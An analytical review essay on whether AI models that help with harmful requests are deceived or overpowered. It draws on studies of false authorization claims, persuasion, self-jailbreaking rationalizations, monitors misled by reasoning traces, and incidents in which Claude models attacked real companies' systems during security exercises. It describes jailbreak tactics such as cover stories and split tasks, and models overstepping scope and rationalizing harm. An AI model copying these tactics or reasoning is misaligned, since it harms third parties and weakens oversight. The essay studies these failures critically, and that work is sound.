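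Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualCrime*, came close to testing this. They told eight models that they were in a simulation and asked them to plan and carry out crimes such as theft and kidnapping. After each run, they showed the model a record of its actions. In some conditions they added that a user had since acted on its output in the real world. They then asked whether the model had produced the actions, who had initiated them and whether the claim about the user was credible. But the model had already finished, so its answers couldn't show whether it would have stopped. The models were also right that the environment was simulated, unlike the Claude models that mistook real systems for replicas.

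In a proper test, the researchers would add the correction before the model wrote anything harmful and leave the story in place. Two different corrections would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Model learns that a real customer will receive the message | Model learns that its usual standards apply inside stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Stops | Carries on, because it sees no real harm |
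| Changed norms | Carries on, if the role's norms permit real harm | Stops |
| Weakened refusal | Carries on | Carries on |

The correction about standards is close to an order, so a model with weakened refusal might simply obey it. The correction about the customer says that the events are real, but a model could treat that statement as part of the story, so it would have to come from outside the fiction, for example in a tool result or the system prompt. Researchers would also need to ask, as Tang and colleagues did, whether the model found it credible.

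## When a model accepts a false claim of authorization, has it been deceived?

A false claim of authorization looks like the clearest case of a deceived model. In a penetration test, security specialists break into a system to find its weaknesses. Their commands may be identical to a criminal's, and the break-in is a crime unless the system's owner ordered it. The bank message is similar, since a bank might order such a message as a test. If a user lies about having permission and the model helps, the lie seems to explain why.

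A model usually can't check whether a claim of authorization is true. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on how AI agents get permission to act, points out that an authorization decision rests on an estimate of the user's intent, not on a verified fact. But the model might help without believing the claim, either because the claim is probably true or because the word "authorized" tends to go with helpful answers. A model can also be mistaken about permission without being lied to. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 acted as though it had permission to attack a real company when nobody had told it so.

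### A hazardous topic is not yet a wrongful request

A request for a penetration test concerns a hazardous topic whether or not the owner agreed to it. It is wrongful only if the owner didn't. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses the difference as a formula:

H = h(T, I, C)

Whether a request counts as harmful depends on its text, the user's intent and the context of use, which includes the user's role, the target and any authorization. Someone who lies about having permission changes the text but not the intent or the context, and the model has to judge from the text alone.

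Schwarz tested whether probes for harm respond to the topic or to the request. He trained them on five models in the usual way, with blatantly harmful requests and everyday harmless ones, and then applied them to 70 matched pairs. Each pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an incident. The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of the 70 on a Llama model.

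The probes detected some of the difference, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Probes trained on matched pairs also recovered the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried this. So the models represent something about the requested action, but a standard harm probe mostly detects the topic. Two of the five models were versions with altered refusal behaviour, and the pairs differed in what the user asked for, not in whether anyone had really authorized it.

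A strong harm signal therefore can't show whether a model that wrote the bank message believed the claim of approval, because this kind of message is dangerous either way.

A low reading is more informative. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that adding a user's stored personal memories to harmful requests moved Qwen3-8B's activations towards those of harmless requests. Context can therefore change the harm signal itself, and a claim of authorization might do the same. But the harmless examples in that study were everyday instructions, so the personal details may have only made the prompts look more ordinary. Wang and colleagues found that harm probes are prone to this kind of error.

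### Three ways to go along with a lie

A model that *believes* the claim treats the bank's approval as settled. A model that gives the claim the *benefit of the doubt* treats the approval as uncertain, but helps because the good of helping if the claim is true outweighs the harm if it is false. A model that uses the claim as a *pretext* would help no matter how doubtful the claim was. The claim gives the model a reason to cite, or contains words that training has linked to compliance.

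A toy calculation shows how the first two differ. Let p be the probability the model gives to the claim, B the benefit of helping if the claim is true, and L the harm of helping if it is false. Helping is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (B + L)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the model should help whenever p is above 0.5. If the harm would be four times as large, p has to be above 0.8. A model with p at 0.7 would help in the first case and refuse in the second, while a model with p at 0.99 would help in both. Models may not calculate anything like this, but the formula makes the predictions easier to see.

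| Change to the prompt | Believes the claim | Gives the benefit of the doubt | Uses it as a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better support for the claim | Little change, since it already accepts the claim | Complies more often | Little change |
| Higher stakes, same claim | Little change | Complies less often | Little change, unless the harm itself now triggers refusal |
| Good evidence that the claim is false | Stops | Stops | Carries on, or finds another reason |
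| A further task that depends on the claim | Acts as if the claim is true | Hedges or asks for confirmation | Ignores the claim |

A model that complies because it believes the false claim is deceived. A model that gives the user the benefit of the doubt is also deceived if the claim moved p across the threshold, although the model knowingly took a risk. If p was already high enough without the claim, the lie made no difference. A model that uses the claim as a pretext is overpowered if it registers that the request is wrongful.

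### What would count as believing the claim?

Some researchers doubt that a language model can believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote Shanahan's argument that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

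The reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may not have any, and propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. The last column shows how they apply to a model that has read that the bank approved the message.

| Standard | What it requires | Applied to the bank's approval |
|---|---|---|
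| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It indicates approval when the context contains proper confirmation, and no approval when the bank denies it |
| Coherence | Rephrasing a statement leaves the reading alone, and negating it reverses the reading | "The bank approved this" and "this has the bank's approval" score alike, and "the bank never approved this" scores the opposite |
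| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on ordinary permissions, such as approved holidays, also works here |
| Use | The model relies on this state when it produces its output | Shifting the state towards "not approved" makes the model refuse |

A researcher must check the measuring instrument's accuracy on easy cases before trusting a reading that indicates the model has accepted something untrue.

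No single standard is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that a truth probe that scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% accuracy when the statements included negations. The probe had learned something that merely coincided with truth in its training data. A probe for authorization could most obviously go wrong by detecting a state that registers only that someone in the text *asserted* permission. That state would be active whenever a user claimed approval, even if the model represented the claim as a lie.

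Models also may not represent truth uniformly across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research in which the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. A belief about whether the bank approved a message exists only within one conversation, so it is more like the role-play topics on which Lampinen and colleagues saw truth readings flip than like general facts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation.

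### The experiment that would show it

If an honest user and a liar type the same words, the model's activations are the same, so no probe could tell a true claim of authorization from a false one. A researcher would need to vary the context, using four versions of each request: one with no claim, one with a bare claim, one with a claim that a trustworthy source in the context confirms, and one with a claim that such a source refutes.

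The researcher would first train a probe for "this has permission" on harmless subjects. The training examples should include claims of permission that the context refutes, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the assertion. The researcher would then apply the probe to the bank message to see whether the model represents the bare claim more like the confirmed one or the refuted one. A reading close to the confirmed version would suggest that the model believes the claim, and one in between would fit the model giving it the benefit of the doubt. If the reading matched the refuted version and the model still complied, the false claim would not have deceived it.

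The last step is to steer the permission state towards "refuted". This should stop a deceived model from complying while leaving its recognition of the hazardous topic largely intact. It should also have little effect on requests where permission is irrelevant, such as one for a cake recipe. Otherwise, the steering may only have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

### What happens when researchers add a claim?

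None of the studies here includes that whole experiment, but *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) comes close to covering the behavioural part. Hu used models as safety monitors, which approve or refuse actions that another AI agent proposes. The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data, would be legitimate only with verified permission. Each came with one of four notes: no claim that the action was authorized, a claim labelled as unverified, a bare claim, or a claim labelled as verified. The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved the actions.

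| Monitor | No claim | Labelled unverified | Bare claim | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

The first four monitors approved actions with a bare claim of authorization about as often as those with a verified one, but far less often when the note said that nobody had checked. This is evidence against the monitors using the word "authorized" as a pretext, because the word was present each time. They seem to have taken the claim at face value. Part of the drop was general caution, though, because the unverified label also cut Llama's approval of safe actions from 70% to 40%.

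Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, almost never approved without a claim of authorization and almost always approved with one, even when the note labelled the claim as unverified. An unverified claim is some evidence of permission, but hardly enough to justify raising the approval rate from 4% to 99%. Either the model ignored the label or the mention of authorization was enough for it to approve.

Hu also attached the notes to 754 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark. Average approval across nine open models rose from 15.6% with no claim to 22.5% with an unverified claim, 29.8% with a bare claim and 36.5% with a verified claim. We would expect this steady rise if models were giving claims the benefit of the doubt, but averaging models that behave like Llama with models that behave like Qwen2.5-3B could produce the same pattern.

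A claim can also gain credibility as it passes between models. When Hu had models compress the notes for storage in memory, between 36% and 90% of the stored notes, depending on the model, omitted that the claim was unverified. A monitor that reads such a note is misled about the evidence, even if the claim was originally marked as unverified.

Claiming authorization can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students were authorized to do this work. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the authorization, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something risky, but when the researchers rewrote the requests to leave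 it out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim flags the request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The second explanation would make the models' suspicion partly reasonable, since a claim that attackers make more often than honest users do should lower a model's trust. A model could also believe the claim and still refuse, if its refusal depends on a narrow harm signal of the kind Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3.

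The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hu's monitors received the claim in a note from elsewhere in the system, while the students made it on their own behalf, as a liar would. The results may also differ partly because they come from different models.

Persuasion can make a model more likely to comply without giving it a false belief about authorization. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with requests for help making regulated drugs. Attributing the request to an authority instead of a stranger raised average compliance from 25% to 35%. The authority in the published example is a long-dead scientist in an imagined scene. The model can hardly have thought that she was asking, and the prompt never stated that anyone had permission.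 Appeals to a family tie (23% to 45%) and to what other people commonly do (57% to 76%) also increased compliance. The paper warns against ranking the techniques because the wording mattered a lot.

If models weighed authority as evidence, speakers with more authority should persuade them more. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of eight models, agents followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no consistent difference between a casual remark by peers and an order from executives. In contrast, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that higher-status speakers persuaded every model more often, and that the effect was larger in smaller models. Neither study concerned permission to do something harmful, so both are only loosely relevant to false claims of authorization.

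A model may also say it accepts a claim but barely act on it. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test of the user's identity. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers couldn't prove who the user was. Qwen, Mistral and Llama graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although they had no outside evidence.

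Qwen and Mistral then wrote that this gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and passwords. The acceptance therefore seems to fail the standard of use. But a model could sincerely believe it was talking to a developer and also believe that developers get no special access through a chat window. Qwen did welcome the user back and offer to help with its code, so accepting the claim had some effect. The researchers also only asked Qwen and Mistral what they would allow, and didn't test this with harmful requests.

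### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it says was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

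The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and, in Anthropic's words, "convinced Claude that it was being used in defensive cybersecurity testing". They also split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. These tactics correspond to the two forms of deception. The cover story gave Claude a false belief about the situation, if Claude believed it, and splitting up the work hid the harm.

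Anthropic describes Claude as having worked without access to the wider malicious context, but some of its other findings fit this poorly. Claude tracked operations over several days and documented every phase of the campaign. It also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a defensive test would rarely require. Perhaps no single instance of Claude saw enough to become suspicious, or the operators' approvals made the work look like a properly supervised test. Claude may also have had the evidence and interpreted it in favour of continuing, which would be biased reasoning.

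The report includes no test that would separate these possibilities. Anthropic writes that the operators had to convince Claude, which implies that it would otherwise have refused, but gives no refusal rates with and without the cover story. Resampling from the recorded sessions could supply those rates, and could also show whether Claude would stop if it learned that the targets had never agreed to a test. The operators are responsible for lying either way. But if Claude would have done most of the separate tasks for anyone who asked, the cover story mattered less than the division of the work, and Claude was deceived mainly by how little of the operation each task revealed.

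## Do written reasoning traces show what a complying model believed?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this chain of thought, or trace, may also show what a model believed. A high harm score from activation readings on the fraudulent bank message shows that the model registered a dangerous kind of request, but not why it went ahead. The trace can sometimes show why. The model might write that the message would help to rob someone, or that the user is probably a security trainer. It might also write nothing on the subject.

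Reasoning traces often include no statement of what the model believed. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labelled the sentences in 1,018 traces that four open reasoning models wrote in response to jailbreak prompts. Sentences that explained away the user's intent appeared 0.77 times per trace on average, so at least 23% of the traces had none. These sentences, together with others that did things like reframe the rules or make a show of caution, made up about 5% of the text. More than half of the sentences were just part of doing the task.

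### An excuse that nobody offered

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak or cover story, to nine open models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In 20% to 60% of these failures, the trace contained at least one sentence that rationalized helping. In one trace, about a request to steal customers' card details from a shop, the rationalization was that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In others, it was that the request was for a story or that a legal exception applied.

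An assumption like this differs from a lie told by the user. A user's claim to be a security professional is weak evidence that they are one, because real security professionals make that claim too. When the model writes the same thing unprompted, it has no new information about the user, so the probability that the user is honest shouldn't change. The assumption may reflect the fact that many people who ask such questions are harmless, which is a fair consideration but not a reason to treat this user as one of them. If the model accepts its own assumption because it was already inclined to help, the cause is biased reasoning, not deception by the user.

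The invented sentence seems to affect what follows. In 102 hand-checked examples from one 7-billion-parameter model, Yong and Bach regenerated the rationalizing sentence until it no longer rationalized. The original sentences raised the model's score on a compliance direction by 3.1 on average and lowered its perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed each score by 0.2 or less. Yong and Bach also brought back refusals by adding the harmfulness direction after the rationalization. However, they had built that direction by instructing a model to label requests safe or unsafe, so it may partly track the verdict the model is about to write rather than its assessment of the harm.

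The same sentences also worked as lies when the researchers attached them to harmful requests, jailbreaking the original chat model and models from another family. But a model can write a rationalization and still answer safely. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 7-billion-parameter model's training cut its harmful answers from 80% to 5%, and about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace containing a rationalization.

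The evidence that these models knew the requests were harmful is weaker than it looks. Yong and Bach report that the models recognized the harm in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking traces, but the definition of self-jailbreaking they gave their automated judge included recognizing the harm, which partly accounts for the high figure. When asked directly, the models also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, but the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

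### Noticing the harm and answering anyway

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated failures in which the model never noted the harm from those in which it noted the harm but later overrode that judgment. They used 2,000 prompts from a public jailbreak data set and had another model check the early part of each trace. The second kind of failure made up nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in their main analysis, and 93.7% in DeepSeek-R1.

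In the five models whose overrides Mao and colleagues classified, 37% to 41% of overrides involved reinterpreting the user's intent as innocent, and 57% to 59% involved deciding that a warning or disclaimer would be enough. A model that warns and then answers need not believe anything false about the user. At most it is mistaken about what a disclaimer achieves, so it looks more overpowered than deceived. Counting these cases may also help explain why Mao and colleagues attribute more failures to self-jailbreaking than Yong and Bach do, since a model can add a warning without assuming anything about who is asking.

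*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) compares jailbreaks with reasoning switched on and off. The cleanest comparison uses the Qwen3 models, because the same model can run with or without reasoning. On one set of requests to the 8-billion-parameter version, reasoning raised the success rate of optimized suffixes from 0.8% to 9.2%, and that of automatically evolved prompts from 22.9% to 40.2%. There were exceptions, such as one attack on a smaller Qwen3 model that worked less often with reasoning on.

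About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes. Yang also concludes that the model knew the question was harmful in about 80% of them, but bases this on a keyword search. The keywords include "illegal" and "unethical", but also "never", "cannot" and "is not", which could appear in any set of instructions. A narrower search, for phrases about checking whether a request was safe, matched fewer than 1% of traces. Neither search is a good measure of what the models recognized.

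### Staying in character

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning traces of models playing a role. They built 400 scenarios around 80 characters, ranging from moral paragons to villains, and rewrote harmful requests to suit each character. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 58% of the plain requests, 16% when it played a paragon and 86% when it played a villain. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 46%, 16% and 84%. Because the requests varied with the character, some of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

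The table shows what a judge model found in the traces of the four models with visible reasoning when they played villains.

| Model | Recognized a risk | Justified the act, for example as a duty to the role | Disregarded the consequences, for example as fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
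| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% |

These results fit the view that a fictional frame changes a model's norms better than the view that it makes the model believe nothing real is at stake. A paragon's story is just as fictional as a villain's, yet it made the models safer. The models dismissed the harm as unreal in few traces, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models appealed to the role in most of theirs. The results are also compatible with Chowdhury and colleagues' activation evidence that models still separated harmful from harmless requests while reading a role-play prompt.

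The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that 92% of successful villain jailbreaks contain a justification after the model has identified the harm. The table doesn't support this, because it reports the two rates separately. Qwen3-32B gave a justification in 92% of its traces and recognized a risk in 66%, so it did both in 58% to 66% of them. GPT-OSS-20B recognized risk most often and seldom justified the act, but it also tended to refuse or drop the character.

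Qin and colleagues tested whether the traces were connected to the answers by having a judge predict, from the trace alone, whether the model would comply. The predictions were right 93.5% of the time. So the traces are informative, but a justification written for a decision the model had already made would predict the answer just as well. Llama-3.1-70B wrote no trace, and its rate of harmful answers still rose from 35% to 76% when its character changed from flawed but good to selfish, so this kind of failure doesn't require a written justification.

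### Refusal can disappear after the last written word

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and followed its score through the trace. In several reasoning models with weak safety training, the score rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop there. These last tokens are fixed markers that close the reasoning section, so they contain no argument for a reader to inspect.

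The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Disabling the 3% that suppressed refusal most cut harmful answers to below 10%. They also fine-tuned two models on only 700 safety examples, chosen for having the largest drops. On one set of requests, harmful answers fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other. This would be expected if the models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

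The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary chats, so a high score halfway through a trace might mean only that the model is reasoning about something dangerous. The effect of silencing the heads is better evidence, because the researchers also measured it in the models' answers.

This is in tension with *Self-Jailbreaking*, which found that perceived harm fell during the reasoning, at the sentences that made excuses. If the excuses gradually reduce the harm a model perceives, they help cause it to comply, and its final state resembles a false belief. If the push towards refusal survives until the reasoning ends, the excuses may be incidental, and the model is overpowered or disconnected. The studies measured different directions, mostly in different models, so both accounts could be right. The trace matters even in the second account, because when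 Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the push towards refusal dropped less and the models refused more often. Measuring harm and refusal separately in the same traces would show how much each account explains.

### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

Training can bias a model's reasoning even when no one rewards the bias itself. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one of five settings and a consistent preference in the others, such as always recommending the safe option or always recommending the risky one. They then gave each trained model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

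As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and wrote more reasons why their answers complied. One trace argued that a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people into fighting racism. The most telling comparison is between the models rewarded for safe choices and those rewarded for risky ones. Each defended the option it had been rewarded for, even though its principles favored the other, so the reward apparently determined the conclusion and the model then wrote arguments for it.

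The main prompt made motivated reasoning easier because it asked for the model's preferred answer before the model worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the models followed the principles more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. Models don't seem to simply copy this habit from people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning and found that models without an assigned persona did not reproduce the human pattern.

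Howe and Carroll also tested whether the reasoning persuades a model acting as a monitor. Using the original Llama 3 8B as the monitor, they counted the answers it correctly flagged when shown only the answer but approved when also shown the trace. That number grew over training in every setting. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, much less often, on at most two of about 60 answers. But companies often use small monitors to save time and money, and a small monitor misled by the reasoning is unlikely to pass the case to a larger one.

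### What the written reasons leave out

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that faithfulness is separate from whether that process was biased. A model can write down exactly the slanted argument it followed, so the trace is faithful but still misleading. It can also write a careful, balanced argument that had no influence on its answer.

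By one summary of earlier experiments, models asked to show their work often don't reveal their true reasoning, and training models to reason doesn't reliably fix this. Traces are safer to trust on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. A model doesn't need a trace to decide whether to help with a fraudulent bank message, since models that write no trace make the same decision. Rewarding honest-looking reasoning is a risky remedy because the model may learn to hide the problem.

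Sometimes a trace clearly omits what led the model to comply. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example of "reasoning-answer inconsistency" in which the trace says that making a substance is illegal and not worth the risk, but the answer helps anyway. A drop in refusal at the closing markers would produce the same mismatch. The omission is harder to notice when the trace gives a plausible reason for complying but something else was responsible.

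### When the model writes "this is harmful" or "this is authorized"

Suppose a model writes that the bank message is harmful and then produces it. The harm is then stated in the model's own context, so disguised wording is no longer a good explanation for its compliance. The model could still believe that the bank had approved the message. It might also have written the warning as a stock phrase, or its perception of harm might have faded by the time it answered. Before calling the model overpowered, a researcher would want to see the harm signal persist into the answer and the model still comply in a correction test.

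The same trace can also contain signs of both deception and overpowering. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 and other models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, often while also writing that the targets were simulated. Such a run would look like a clear case of overpowering if a report quoted only the reasoning about harm, or of deception if it quoted only the claim that the targets were simulated.

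If the model writes that the message is authorized, a researcher can first check where that claim came from. If the user or a document made it, the model may have been deceived. If nothing in the context supports it, the model made it up, and biased reasoning is the better starting hypothesis. In either case, the researcher can delete the sentence and have the model continue from that point, with similar sentences blocked. If the model complies as often as before, the stated authorization probably didn't cause it to comply. If it complies less often, the sentence mattered, but perhaps only because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. A correction test is then more useful for telling whether the model believed the claim or used it as a pretext.

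## Were Claude models deceived when they attacked real systems described to them as simulated?

Claude's break-ins during security exercises in 2026 are a better test of the distinction between deceived and overpowered models than most jailbreaks. Nobody was trying to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic had the complete transcripts to experiment on, and the prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access.

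The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The models went wrong by breaking into systems that belonged to outsiders. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left it connected to the internet, and the prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training, but they ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

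### Two diagnoses in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the attacks largely to the models' "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this reading, the models were deceived, and the main remedy was to seal the test environments properly.

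Some facts in the same post don't fit that reading well. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

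Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was more cautious about the same model. Mythos 5 had also targeted real people during an exercise run by AISI. Although the model had called its targets simulated in that exercise too, AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and that its analysis so far presented "a mixed picture".

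*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 9, 2026) withdrew the company's July interpretation. It instead attributed the models' behavior to biased reasoning and to recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic still held that the models had a false belief, but now thought they had partly produced it themselves and then protected it. It did not conclude that the models knew the systems were real, and it found no evidence, for example, that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

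Anthropic used four kinds of evidence: the models' written reasoning, their answers to questions researchers asked after pausing a transcript, resampling, and readings of their activations. It says it trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising after July, when the models' own statements had misled the company. Resampling is better evidence about deception because it measures what the model does when the facts it is given change. Anthropic also has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, since language models did most of the grading and their errors should affect both conditions similarly.

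Anthropic was still investigating itself, so an outside check matters. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for an eight-week investigation that the two can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. AISI is also giving METR access to transcripts of its own incident.

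### Claude Opus 4.7 knew the company was real

Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company with nearly the same name, where it copied and altered user records. The same thing happened in four separate runs.

Researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether this was a real operating company. It answered yes 89% of the time and never answered no. When they asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. They also asked what the system was, and the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

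As a rough check, the benefit-of-the-doubt formula for authorization claims justifies acting on a probability of about 75% only if the possible harm is less than three times the possible benefit. The benefit here was a solved exercise, and the harm was a break-in affecting a real company's users. So the attack looks hard to justify even by the model's own estimates, although the model gave them in answer to a researcher's question and they may not have influenced the attack.

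The resampling results separate belief about reality from belief about permission. The table breaks down the overall rates into reading and more aggressive steps.

| What researchers added | Only read material | Tampered, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
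| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rival reading is that Opus 4.7 had no real belief about permission and simply didn't care. In replays of key moments, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. And when researchers followed up by asking who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. That question gave the model no new facts, so it already had what it needed to see the problem. (The question was leading, though, because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant.)

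Indifference to permission doesn't explain the banner's effect, however, because an indifferent model should have continued at much the same rate after reading that it had no permission. Opus 4.7 is therefore best described as deceived about permission, although nobody lied to it on that point. The matching name, the open connection and the lack of any stated scope in the prompt made it easy to assume it had permission, and the model never checked.

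The fourth incident looks similar. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abort the exercise but failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's system, which it treated in its reasoning as part of the exercise. It never described the environment as simulated. When researchers asked, it always claimed to have authorization and never concluded that its targets were most likely unrelated third parties. Anthropic has not resampled this transcript, so the conclusion that the model was deceived is provisional and rests on the model's own statements.

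### The internal research model looked for the truth and missed it

The internal research model is roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. It then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast.

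The model labelled 31% of this evidence as pointing to a real system, 38% as pointing to a simulated one and 24% as ambiguous. A separate instance labelled 66% as pointing to a real system. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original error was not a fluke.

In July Anthropic had treated the model's eventual decision to stop as an encouraging sign that newer models respond better. Resampling showed not only how rare that outcome was but also what it depended on:

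| What researchers changed | Stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Identifying details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning began with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real | 100% |

The last row is strong evidence that the model's conclusion controlled what it did. A model using the simulation as a pretext should have continued at least sometimes. But the researchers wrote that conclusion into the model's own reasoning, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have written. The neutral statement controls for the interruption but not for that tendency. The experiment also shows only what the model does once it has concluded that a target is real. Reading a real company's name seldom led it to stop, so the model mostly failed to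 infer from the evidence that the target was real.

Two further experiments suggest that strong pressure to find a legitimate target led the model to misjudge what counted as one. In one, researchers replayed the deliberation with only unambiguous signs of a real internet. The model interpreted them correctly and never attacked those targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. In the other, they told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then quit within four turns every time when restarted from the point where it found its target dead, and within ten turns 40% of the time when restarted from its deliberation about the internet. Being allowed to quit seems to have relieved some of the pressure.

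Its answers to hypothetical questions show the same tendency. Researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. When asked about bias, it admitted at least some in every response and admitted it fully in 60%, but this is weak confirmation because the question had already described the bias.

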